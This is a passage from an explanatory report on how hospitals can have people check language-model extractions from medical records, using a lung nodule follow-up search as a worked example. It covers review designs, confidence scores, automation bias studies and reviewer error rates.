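Merging is harder because it requires a rule for every kind of conflict. For a patient's highest cancer stage, Sivaraman's team could take the maximum of the extracted values. They found no such rule for cancer recurrence, where a biopsy, a scan and a clinician's note may each give a different date. For the nodule search, a chest CT completed after the recommendation should override any older note that calls the scan outstanding, but a note that a scan is booked should not. If no rule fits, the software should keep the conflicting values and send them to a reviewer.

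Besides impossible dates, rule checks can catch contradictions, such as a scan recorded as both done and refused. In *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026), which concerns patients' social circumstances, the software deleted any item that lacked a required field or contained an invalid value. That may be acceptable in research, but in the nodule search, deleting a recommendation because it has no due date could cause an overdue patient to be missed. The software should send the record to a person instead. The system described in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar safeguard. If a patient has skipped an essential check, such as daily blood pressure readings, the software marks the case as urgent regardless of the model's rating.

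### Four ways to choose which records people read

The hospital can have people review every record, only the flagged records, those the model is least certain about, or those on which two models disagree. The earlier estimates assumed one minute per record. That may be enough to read a CT report, but a reviewer who also has to look for later scans needs longer, so the costs below assume four minutes.

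All of the numbers in the table and in this paragraph are invented. The table assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. For review by confidence, it also assumes that the 2,000 least certain unflagged records contain 60 of the 100 missed patients. For the last two rows, it assumes a second model that is as accurate as the first, misses 60 of the same patients and produces 500 of the same false positives.

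| Design | Records read | Hours | Overdue patients found | False positives left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every record | 20,000 | 1,333 | 1,000 (100%) | 0 |
| Flagged records only | 1,850 | 123 | 900 (90%) | 0 |
| Flagged records and the 2,000 least certain unflagged ones | 3,850 | 257 | 960 (96%) | 0 |
| Only records on which two models disagree | 980 | 65 | 940 (94%) | 500 |
| All records that either model flags | 2,340 | 156 | 940 (94%) | 0 |

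Reviewing every record can reveal both kinds of error, but only if reviewers read the record itself. If they see only the values the model extracted, they can't find what it missed, even if they review all 20,000. Reviewers also won't find a scan done at a hospital whose records they can't see.

Reviewers who check only the records the model flags can't find the cases it missed. Sensitivity therefore can't rise above the model's 90%, and it falls if reviewers reject a correct flag.

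Review by confidence adds 133 hours and finds 60 more patients, or about one every 2.2 hours. Reading the remaining 16,150 records would take another 1,077 hours and find 40 patients, or about one every 27 hours. Review by confidence can't catch errors that the model makes with confidence.

Review by disagreement requires the least reviewing, but nobody reads the 1,360 records that both models flag, so 500 patients who aren't overdue get a letter. Nobody finds the 60 overdue patients whom both models miss, either. Reviewing every record that either model flags would prevent the unnecessary letters but would still miss those 60 patients. If the two models' errors were unrelated, only 10 overdue patients would be missed by both, so the value of a second model depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

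The earlier rule for deciding when to review helps to choose between these designs. A one-minute review counted as 0.1 units of harm, so a four-minute review counts as about 0.4. Four-minute reviews are therefore worthwhile for a group of records if between 2% and 60% of the patients in it are overdue. The flagged records (49% overdue) and the 2,000 least certain unflagged records (3%) qualify, but the other 16,150 (0.25%) don't. Reading all the unflagged records, which was just worthwhile at one minute each, clearly isn't at four.

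The records that both models flag fall just outside the range, because 63% of these patients are overdue. The 500 needless letters would do 500 units of harm, while reading the 1,360 records would take effort equal to 544 units. These amounts are close, and skipping the review might also take the software outside the FDA's exemption for decision support, so the hospital should probably review these records.

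### Whether the model's confidence predicts its errors

Software can get a confidence score from a language model in two common ways. It can read the probabilities that the model assigned to the words it wrote, or it can prompt the model to rate its own certainty.

Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*. They had a model read reports of heart CT scans and extract how narrow each coronary artery was. For 110 of 1,077 arteries, its answer differed from that of a radiologist who had read the same report, almost always by one step on a six-step scale. The most useful confidence score was the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. When the team split the arteries at the median score, 69 of the 110 errors were in the less certain group and 41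 were in the more certain group.

On its own, this score was only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.58. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A prediction based on the severity of the narrowing, the amount of calcium and the artery involved reached 0.81. Adding the confidence score raised this to 0.86.

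If confidence predicted missed cases in the nodule search no better than it predicted errors in this study, the hospital would have to read about half of the unflagged records to find 63 of the 100 missed patients. That would take 605 hours, compared with 133 hours for the 2,000 least certain records. Assuming that those 2,000 records contain 60 missed patients is therefore optimistic unless the hospital combines confidence with other information. A word search might do nearly as well. In the earlier example, the 3,000 unflagged reports that mentioned a nodule included 80 of the missed patients, and reading them would take 200 hours, or 2.5 hours per patient found.

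Reviewers also can't rely on the model's confidence score to tell them whether a finding is true of the patient, because the score gives little information about whether the report itself is right. Many of the patients in the heart study later had an invasive examination that shows the arteries more reliably. For 476 of 1,641 arteries, it contradicted the CT report on whether there was a serious narrowing, and the model's confidence scores were about the same for these arteries as for the rest. In a smaller group that the team could check, the model had correctly extracted 38 of 42 contradicted results from the CT report.

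Some teams set a cutoff on the model's confidence and send every extraction below it to a person. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, chose cutoffs so that at most 10% of the accepted extractions would be wrong. On 100 chest X-ray reports, this meant rejecting 59.3% of what GPT-4.1 extracted but only 19.6% of what Llama-4-Maverick extracted, although the two models were about equally accurate. The difference arose because GPT-4.1 was more often confident when wrong. With a limit of 5%, the method rejected everything from both models.

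The paper describes the limit as a guarantee, but in its results 12% to 13% of the accepted extractions were wrong. The method also covers only what the model extracted, because anything it didn't extract has no score. To score unflagged records, the hospital has to ask the model a yes-or-no question about every patient and record its confidence in each "no".

Both models did worst on findings that radiologists had worded cautiously, with phrases such as "cannot exclude". At the 10% limit, the method sent all of these findings to a person. A hospital could pick them out without a confidence score by searching for such phrases. On drug labels, which follow a standard structure, GPT-4.1's confidence scores were mostly too low, so a cutoff that works for one type of document may fail for another.

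Asking the model to rate itself seems to work even less well. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the correlation between models' self-ratings and their accuracy was at most 0.124. GPT-4o mini rated 84% of its answers 9 out of 10, so it is almost impossible to pick out the least certain ones. These models are old, and newer ones may rate themselves better. The hospital can test this on the records it has already labelled by checking how many of the model's known errors are among the answers it rated lowest.

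### Whether agreement between models means they are right

*From API to Action* compared four models that extracted data from 67 clinical trials. The models agreed less than half the time on which part of the body each trial targeted, yet experts found their answers between 93.7% and 98.9% accurate. Most disagreements came from different wording for the same thing or from trials that had no target to extract. Disagreement therefore sent many correct answers to review. The few errors that all four models made were more dangerous, including one about a trial that combined non-invasive treatments with surgery to stimulate the brain.

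Different models can make the same mistake when a record is hard for anyone to read. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, a model failed on eight notes, and at least one of two human reviewers also made an error on four of them. Some notes discussed radiotherapy that the patient might need later, and others described several tumours when doctors planned to treat only some of them. A second model would probably struggle with these notes too. These errors are few, but they suggest that adding a model, or even a person, helps least with the most confusing records.

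Agreement can also be more reliable for one answer than for another. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used models to sort 300 patient messages by how soon someone should respond. Agreement between two models was reliable when they judged that a patient could manage at home, but not when they judged that a clinician should look at the message within a day or two. Part of the reason is probably prevalence, since almost half of the messages concerned problems that patients could manage at home and only 12% needed urgent review. Although the study used messages, prevalence affects searches of medical records too. In the nodule search, the two models are right about 99.7% of the patients whom neither flags, but only about 63% of those whom both flag.

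A cheaper check is to run the same model several times and take the majority answer, as the study of social circumstances did with three runs per note. This removes errors that vary from run to run, but not those the model makes every time, such as misreading a local abbreviation. If the hospital pays for a second opinion, it should use a model from a different developer or a keyword search, and count how many cases in its labelled records both the first model and the second method miss. For a yes-or-no question, it should compare only the final answers, so that differences in wording don't create extra work.

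### Sending single fields to review

The hospital can also have people review some fields and accept the model's answers for the rest. In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) looked for a basis for choosing which fields to review in ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. They had three models fill in 185 fields for each of 49 reports from a Canadian clinic. The best model got 86.0% of the fields right on average, and a research assistant working by hand got 98.4% right.

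The model and the research assistant made different kinds of errors. The model did well on dates (97.3%) and numbers (92.7%), and worse on free text (80.0%) and on fields with a fixed list of options (77.3%), where it had to interpret negation or match a radiologist's wording to the list. The assistant rarely misunderstood a report but made data-entry mistakes, such as failing to split the three dimensions of a nodule across three fields. Software can catch many such mistakes, which leaves people more time for the fields that need interpretation.

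This division of labour is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only eight fields contained dates or numbers. The figures by field type, weighted by the number of fields of each type, average about 78%, but the overall score is 86%, so the team must have calculated the two differently. Other studies, such as the one on the heart registry, found dates among the hardest items for models. The ultrasound reports probably contained few dates, while the registry questions drew on whole medical records. A hospital should therefore use its own error rates, not the type of field, to decide which fields to review.

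Naming the seven most important fields in the prompt raised average accuracy only from 87.0% to 88.8%, less than the usual variation between reports. For a few reports, the best model got fewer than 65% of the fields right, because the format was unusual or the text contained many negated or conditional statements. Checking only selected fields isn't enough for such reports, so someone should read the whole report if several fields fail the rule checks or the layout is unfamiliar.

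The same group built a review tool, EndoExtract, on this idea (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026). It requires people to check five fields that need clinical judgment, such as the type of endometriosis, and accepts more than 150 others unless someone chooses to edit them. The team based this split on what two research assistants said they trusted, and describes the other fields as quantitative. But in the error study, only 6 of the 185 fields were numeric, while 157 had a fixed list of options, the type on which the model did worst. If EndoExtract uses a similar list of fields, most of those it accepts without review have fixed options.

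In the nodule search, software can check the due date by adding the recommended interval to the date of the CT. Reviewers should spend most of their time judging whether a later scan was the one the radiologist recommended and whether a note gives a good reason to skip the follow-up scan.

### What the screen should show

The research assistants in the EndoExtract study needed four or five steps to open each report, then highlighted the important passages by hand before copying anything into a spreadsheet. They said long sessions tired them and made errors more likely. EndoExtract opens the original report with one click and highlights the passages behind each value. The designers put the highlights in the report so that reviewers would see the surrounding text and not confuse the model's output with the record. They left out confidence scores because reviewers would have had to keep interpreting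 them.

Four experts discussed the tool in a workshop. They found that highlights made interpretive fields easier to check, but numbers still took effort because the reviewer had to work out which measurement each one referred to. They preferred an empty field to an unsupported value, and wanted the tool to mark empty fields so that reviewers didn't have to search for them. They worried most that highlights and automatic checks would falsely reassure reviewers and encourage them to skim. For example, a reviewer who reads only the highlighted sentence may miss a note in the next one that the patient declined the scan. The workshop didn't measure how often this happens, but the next section covers experiments on automation bias that address the same risk.

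Highlighting a sentence in the CT report can show reviewers that a radiologist recommended a scan, but it can't show that the scan was never done, which is the most important fact in the nodule search. The screen therefore needs a dated list of all later chest imaging, with a link to each report, and a list of the hospitals whose records the search couldn't reach. If the imaging list is empty, the screen should show whether the software found nothing or couldn't search at all.

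The reviewer should choose between "overdue", "scan done", "good reason to skip" and "cannot tell", with none preselected. For "scan done", the screen should ask for the date and the report. An unflagged record may have nothing to highlight, so the screen should open the full CT report instead of an empty table. It should also let reviewers add findings that the model missed, so that they don't have to make those corrections somewhere else.

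### How much time and accuracy reviewers gain

In the bowel disease study at Mount Sinai, two residents, one fellow and one medical student each worked through the records of 20 patients, ten by hand and ten by correcting the model's proposals on a screen linked to the source notes. With the two-stage software described earlier, their median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6, and accuracy rose from 68% to 89%. The gain in accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 32 percentage points, based on 207 values for each method.

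Reviewers saved the most time on facts they would otherwise have searched for. Finding the date of diagnosis took a median of 65 seconds by hand and 13 with the model. There was no clear difference in time for smoking history. Neuse and colleagues suggest that people working by hand may stop once they find a plausible value, or miss a mention, which would explain why accuracy improved most for facts spread over several notes.

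The model's weakness was that it missed values. When the team tested it alone on 12 items, it averaged 69% accuracy. It averaged 92% on nine of them and scored 0% on the other three, for which it identified no correct values. It supplied a value where the reference standard had none in only 1.2% of possible cases. The team wants a later version to let reviewers add values that the model missed.

The study included only 38 patients and four trainees from one centre. Before choosing the patients, the team excluded those above the 80th and below the 20th percentile, apparently by the amount of documentation, so the time saved on the longest records is unknown. It also left out items with fewer than four entries, so the results give little information about rare findings. One clinician made the reference standard. According to the methods section, this standard matched 81% of the values on which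 independent raters agreed, but the discussion reports a match in every case where two people working by hand agreed. The gain in speed is large enough to be credible despite these problems, but the gain in accuracy is less certain because it depends on the reference standard.

The pilot by Zhang and colleagues found no such saving. Three physicians reviewed 24 model-written drafts for patients with chronic diseases, on a screen that showed each passage next to the data behind it. They changed only about 8% of the content, but on average they rated reviewing as at least as much effort as writing the reports themselves, because they felt responsible for checking everything. These are ratings, not measured times, and the tasks also differ. At Mount Sinai, the model did much of the searching, and nobody used the results to advise a patient.

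Reviewing nodule findings before contacting patients combines the two situations, because the reviewer has to search the record and is responsible for what happens next. The hospital should time its reviewers on about 50 records before planning their hours. If a careful check takes eight minutes instead of four, reviewing the flagged records alone will take 247 hours.

### Settling disputes and storing decisions

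Reviewers will often disagree. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two experts answered 500 questions about the long records of patients with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. They agreed directly on 65.2%. Of the disagreements that went on to adjudication, about three quarters involved equivalent answers or clinically unimportant differences, and only 8.4% were clinically significant. The hospital can save work by asking a third person to decide only when the two answers would lead to different actions. In September, for example, a third person would need to settle a disagreement about whether the patient refused a scan, but not one about whether it was due on 3 or 10 May.

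Clinicians seem to disagree most about what a record doesn't contain. In *VeriFact* (2025), they judged whether patients' notes supported short statements, most of which a model had written or broken down from longer texts. They agreed on 88.5% of the statements drawn from model-written summaries. Among statements that at least one clinician considered unsupported or not addressed by the notes, agreement was between 31% and 51%. Some of this drop is expected because that group excludes the statements everyone accepted. The disagreement still matters for the nodule search, where a patient is considered overdue because the record contains no later scan. The hospital should write down how far back and in which systems a reviewer must look before concluding that there was no later scan.

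A reviewer's correction shouldn't automatically override the model. In the disagreements that Zhong and colleagues examined, the best model was more accurate than staff without clinical training on seven of the eight items, and about as accurate as junior medical students. If a trained abstractor wants to reject a flag, the screen could require a reason, such as the date of the later scan, and send the record to a nurse if the abstractor can't give one. The written rules for disputes should also specify which source takes precedence. The clinicians in Sivaraman's study relied on the type of note, its date and whether it came from their own hospital, but projects may reasonably rank these differently.

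Besides the review details that the hospital may need as legal evidence, the system should store the model's original value, the corrected value, the reason for the change and the name of anyone who settled a dispute. EndoExtract keeps a separate file with the human corrections, and the Mount Sinai tool also logs how long reviewers spend on each item. With these records, the hospital can see which fields people correct most often and which reviewers rarely change anything. Only the confirmed value should reach the list of patients to contact, to avoid a mix-up like the one behind the false diabetes diagnosis in London.

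Each confirmed finding also needs the date when the reviewer last checked for a scan. A patient who was overdue on Monday may have had the scan by Friday, so staff should check for new imaging just before they send the letter. If the reviewer decided the patient didn't need a scan, the stored reason keeps next year's search from sending the same record back for another four minutes of review.

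## Whether reviewers catch the model's errors

The calculations so far assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. In experiments, people who check a model's output miss many, and sometimes most, of its errors. They also reject some correct output or introduce errors into it. Both kinds of mistake change which patients get a letter about an overdue lung scan.

### How checking fails

Automation bias is more likely when people have a heavy workload, a complex task, too little time or a lot of trust in the software, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*. The article adds that hospitals can reduce the bias but can't reliably remove it.

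*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* explains that people also defer more to software when its output is hard to verify. In the nodule search, the hardest fact to verify is that the patient hasn't had the scan. Reviewers are therefore most likely to accept the model's answer on this fact, which is probably also the one it gets wrong most often.

Wrong findings usually look like correct ones. For example, the finding "overdue since March" looks the same on the screen whether or not the patient had a scan in April. In a study of endometriosis reports, Li and colleagues found that a model still returned well-formed answers when it had misinterpreted a report.

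Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that omissions are hard to notice because they leave no text for a checker to look at. The researchers gave language models the transcript of a consultation and asked them to score two versions of the clinical note, one correct and one with a single error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the models gave the faulty note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the instructions. When the error was a missing fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

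Human reviewers don't seem to find omissions harder to catch than other errors, but they still miss many. Fox and colleagues cite one study in which physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of omissions and about the same share of other errors. In another, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, a figure Fox's team considers optimistic. Some of the team work for Composo, which runs automated checks of this kind, so they have an interest in showing that the usual checks fail.

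### Experiments with deliberate errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians notice errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington edited 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of those four, and only one physician corrected them all.

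Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and two replies that missed an emergency. In one of these, the draft attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug, and only 5 of the 20 physicians noticed the mistake.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital therefore can't assume that a reviewer who edited a draft also found the error.

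The researchers suspect that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That would make a very accurate model harder to supervise than a mediocre one. In the nodule search, more than half of the flags are wrong, so reviewers will see errors often and may stay more alert. However, all the physicians in the study worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made without AI. Some may not have known the current vaccination advice.

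Training in the use of AI doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

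According to the preprint, physicians given the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If it made no difference in the other three, it lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases with errors. The flawed advice lowered scores even though physicians had more than 12 minutes per case and the advice was wrong half the time.

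Both groups received AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. After reviewing this trial and others in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

Sánchez also describes a larger effect among 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

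Wrong advice can also mislead people who read text instead of images. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports on 15 invented breast imaging cases. Each report came with a cancer risk estimate, which was deliberately wrong in about half of the readings. The table shows how often residents recommended the right next step.

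| Residents | Correct estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten early in their training | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Ten advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The less experienced residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates, with a median confidence of 3 out of 5 compared with 4 for the correct ones, but they often followed the wrong ones anyway. The advanced residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was only 1. The wrong estimates differed from the correct ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, which may have made them unusually easy for an experienced reader to spot, whereas a due date that is two months off is much harder to notice.

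### Checking a finding against the record

Checking an extracted finding is a narrower task than diagnosing a patient or answering a message. The physicians in those experiments often needed medical knowledge to notice an error, while a reviewer with a source quote can compare two short pieces of text. Reviewers would probably miss fewer errors than those physicians did when the quote contradicts the finding. The experiments are more relevant when the quote supports a wrong finding, for example that a patient needs a scan when the patient has already had it at another hospital.

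Clinicians don't always use the evidence they have. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that a computer had interpreted. When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

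In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, first by hand and then by editing a model's drafts. Editing took a median of 32 seconds per note, compared with 69.5 seconds for writing by hand. The researchers found one invented statement in the 50 drafts, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

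That is a good result, but it comes from only six people handling a single error. The physicians had also written their own notes on the same patients at least an hour earlier, so they may have remembered that the patient had no splint. A reviewer in the nodule search usually knows nothing about the patient beforehand.

The drafts also left out information in six cases. The physicians' handwritten notes for those cases omitted the same item 21 times out of 36, so Song and colleagues consider these details unimportant. They didn't report whether the physicians added the missing items when editing the drafts. Three other physicians, who didn't know which notes were which, rated the drafts slightly more complete and correct before editing than after. The average correctness score fell from 4.45 to 4.38 out of 5. This difference is tiny, but it suggests that editing can also make a good draft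 worse.

The closest direct test is a randomised trial by Parikh, Kolla and Beothy, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. Research staff read cancer patients' records and extracted the facts that determine whether a patient can join a clinical trial, such as tumour stage. The trial used hundreds of real records and compared staff alone, AI alone, and staff with AI, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*.

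Staff who reviewed records with AI were right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for staff alone. With AI, accuracy rose from 81% to 91% for biomarkers, measurable features of a tumour that can guide treatment, but fell for ECOG performance status, a score for how well a patient manages daily life. Both groups took about 37 minutes per record. Parikh suggests in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* that staff with AI spent less time searching and more time checking, which may have kept them from relying too much on the AI.

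Parikh and colleagues attribute the weaker results in some areas to automation bias. This is plausible, since staff who reviewed similar records without AI did better in those areas. Even with AI and 37 minutes per record, staff got about a quarter of the answers wrong. The overall accuracy doesn't show how many of those errors came from the AI and how many from the staff. The staff also worked on past records, and Oncology News' *Human–AI collaboration improves accuracy of oncology clinical trial pre-screening* notes that the approach still needs testing in live clinical settings.

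*OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* reports how accurately an AI tool extracted findings from eye surgery records, both alone and after people reviewed its answers. The difference gives a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. The last column shows the minimum share of the tool's errors that reviewers must have corrected to produce the improvement.

| Task | Errors by the tool alone | Errors after review | Share of errors corrected |
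|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, such as the date of surgery | 3.5% | 1.1% | At least 69% |
| Advanced, such as complications after surgery | 7.4% | 4.4% | At least 40% |

The reviewers may have corrected more than this and introduced some new errors. If they introduced none, they accepted about 30% of the tool's errors on basic tasks and 60% on advanced ones. Review was still more accurate than reading by hand, which was 82% accurate overall, and it also raised accuracy at Mount Sinai. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomised trial on research papers, can't show whether people catch errors, because all 20 of its answers were correct, with or without a model.

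Reviewers may overlook a model's errors, and a hospital could then mistake their few corrections for evidence that the model is accurate. *One note in three* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the errors the automated reviewer reported may not have been real. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians often disagreed about whether errors reported this way were genuine.

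### The nodule search with reviewers who make mistakes

Suppose reviewers in the nodule search accept 20% of the false positives and reject 3% of the correct flags. These rates are invented, and 20% is optimistic compared with most of the results above.

| | Correct flags | False positives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 873 | 190 | 1,063 |
| Rejected | 27 | 760 | 787 |
| Total | 900 | 950 | 1,850 |

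The hospital contacts 1,063 patients, 190 of them wrongly, so 82% of the letters go to patients who are really overdue, compared with 49% without review. But reviewers also reject 27 patients whom the model had correctly flagged, which raises the number of missed cases from 100 to 127 and lowers the sensitivity of the whole process from 90% to 87.3%.

With the earlier weights of 1 for a needless contact and 20 for a missed patient, the 190 needless contacts and 27 wrong rejections add up to 730 units of harm (190 + 540). Contacting everyone without review would cause 950. Review therefore prevents 220 units of harm, or 0.12 per record, which justifies spending little more than a minute on each. If reviewers accepted two thirds of the false positives, as the physicians did with errors in Biro's study, the total would be about 1,170, and the hospital would do less harm without review.

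The earlier rule for deciding when to review needs two more terms. Let *a* be the share of false positives that reviewers accept and *r* the share of correct flags that they reject. *R* is still the cost of a review and *p* the probability that the finding is correct. Review is better than acting without it when

p < ((1 − a) × harm of a false positive − R) / ((1 − a) × harm of a false positive + r × harm of a missed case).

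If reviewers never make mistakes, *a* and *r* are zero and the right-hand side is the same upper limit as before. With the invented error rates, the limit drops from 90% to 50% for a one-minute review and from 60% to 29% for a four-minute review. About 49% of the flags are correct, so a one-minute review is only just worthwhile and a four-minute review isn't.

The hospital may still have reason to keep the four-minute review. The law may require one, and the result depends heavily on the weights. If a needless contact counts as 1.7 units or more instead of 1, the review is worthwhile again. The group that set the weights should therefore revisit them once it knows how often its reviewers make mistakes.

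The hospital can also ask reviewers to keep a patient on the list when they are unsure. Suppose they then accept 30% of the false positives but reject only 1% of the correct flags. The hospital would send 285 needless letters instead of 190 and wrongly drop 9 patients instead of 27. The total harm would fall from 730 units to 465.

### Reading the record before seeing the model's answer

In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), people extracted every result from the research papers before GPT-4 was used, so they had no model answer to defer to. GPT-4 then compared their entries with the paper, and a person settled each disagreement. This order was meant to avoid automation bias, but the study didn't compare it with the usual order, in which the model extracts first and a person reviews its output.

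The drawback is that people do all the reading, so the model saves little or no time. For the nodule search, a compromise would be to show the reviewer the CT report and the dated list of later scans, ask whether the patient is overdue, and only then show the model's finding. The software could ask the reviewer to look again if the two answers differ.

Reviewers who saw only flagged records would still know that the model had flagged each patient. The hospital could mix in some unflagged records so that reviewers can't tell which patients were flagged. Reviewing the extra records takes time, but it may also turn up a few patients the model missed.

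### Warning cues and test errors

A randomised trial provides evidence that warnings can help. In the trial, reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

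The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The hospital could easily copy the reminder about accuracy by telling its reviewers that about half of the flags in this search are wrong and updating that figure after each audit.

The coloured light is riskier because models often make the same mistakes. In the earlier example with two models, both wrongly flagged the same 500 patients. A green light on those records could make reviewers more likely to accept the wrong flags. Before using such a rating, the hospital should use its labelled records to check how many of the model's errors would get a green light.

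A hospital can measure how well reviewers catch errors by adding deliberate ones, as experiments do. It can take records whose correct answers it already knows, attach wrong findings to some of them, and mix all of these records into the reviewers' normal work. The wrong findings should resemble mistakes the model makes, such as overlooking a scan at another hospital. An obvious mistake, such as a due date in 1925, would only test whether reviewers are paying attention.

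If reviewers accept 10 of 50 wrong findings, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 34%. A sample of this size is enough to detect a serious problem, but not to rank individual reviewers. The test should also include correct findings, because wrongly rejecting them does a lot of harm. Reviewers should know that the hospital uses test records, and the software must keep these records off the list of patients to contact.

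Test errors may also keep reviewers attentive, though the experiments above didn't test this. They would probably help most with a highly accurate model, where a reviewer might otherwise go a whole day without seeing a mistake. In the nodule search, reviewers already see many false positives from the model, so test errors would mainly be useful for measuring how often reviewers catch mistakes.

### Workload and experience

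Limiting how much people review each day is a sensible response to fatigue and time pressure, but the studies above don't establish what the limit should be. Li and colleagues designed their EndoExtract tool so that staff can review records in batches at their own pace. They also expect checking habits to change as people get used to the tool. A reviewer who is careful in the first week may be less careful in the tenth, so the hospital should repeat its tests.

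Three reviewers, each working no more than two hours a day, would need about 21 working days to complete the 123 hours of four-minute reviews. Managers may be tempted to clear the backlog by asking reviewers to go faster. However, more time doesn't guarantee careful checking, as Qazi's trial showed with 12 minutes per case.

Experience seems to help. The advanced residents resisted wrong estimates much better than the beginners, and the least experienced of the Seoul physicians kept the invented splint. But even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Reviewers' experience should also suit the task. A senior lung specialist may be better at judging whether a patient still needs a scan, while a trained abstractor may be better at finding a scan in the records.

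### Second readers

A second reviewer can make the results better or worse, depending on which records they read. The table assumes that both reviewers have the same error rates as before, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that the second reviewer's decision is final. Harm includes needless contacts and wrongly rejected patients, but not the 100 patients the model missed or the time spent on review.

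| Design | Needless contacts | Correct flags rejected | Harm | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 190 | 27 | 730 | 0 |
| Second reviewer reads the accepted records | 38 | 53 | 1,098 | 71 |
| Second reviewer reads the rejected records | 342 | 1 | 362 | 52 |

Double-checking the patients whom the hospital is about to contact removes most of the needless letters, but it nearly doubles the number of overdue patients whom reviewers reject and increases the total harm. Reading the rejected records instead finds 26 of the 27 overdue patients among them, but adds 152 needless letters. With these weights, the benefit slightly outweighs the extra 52 hours of work. For a change of medication, where a false positive does more harm than a missed case, the second reader should concentrate on the accepted findings.

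In practice, two reviewers will sometimes make the same mistake for the same reason, such as a later scan missing from the record, so a second reader will help less than the table suggests. The hospital should hide the first reviewer's decision from the second, who might otherwise accept a colleague's judgment as readily as a model's output.

A model is a cheaper second reader but can be unreliable. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers added errors to a table of data that people had extracted from ten sources, then asked a model to check it. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. When the researchers swapped entries between rows or columns, it missed all 40 wrong cells and cited page numbers in support of them. A newer model may do better, but the hospital should test any automated second reader with deliberate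 errors too.

### Asking for reasons

Explanations from the software don't reliably help reviewers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that AI explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. Reviewers can instead be asked for their own reasons, but this can easily become a formality. If reviewers have to enter why a patient is overdue, they can copy the source quote into the box without checking anything else.

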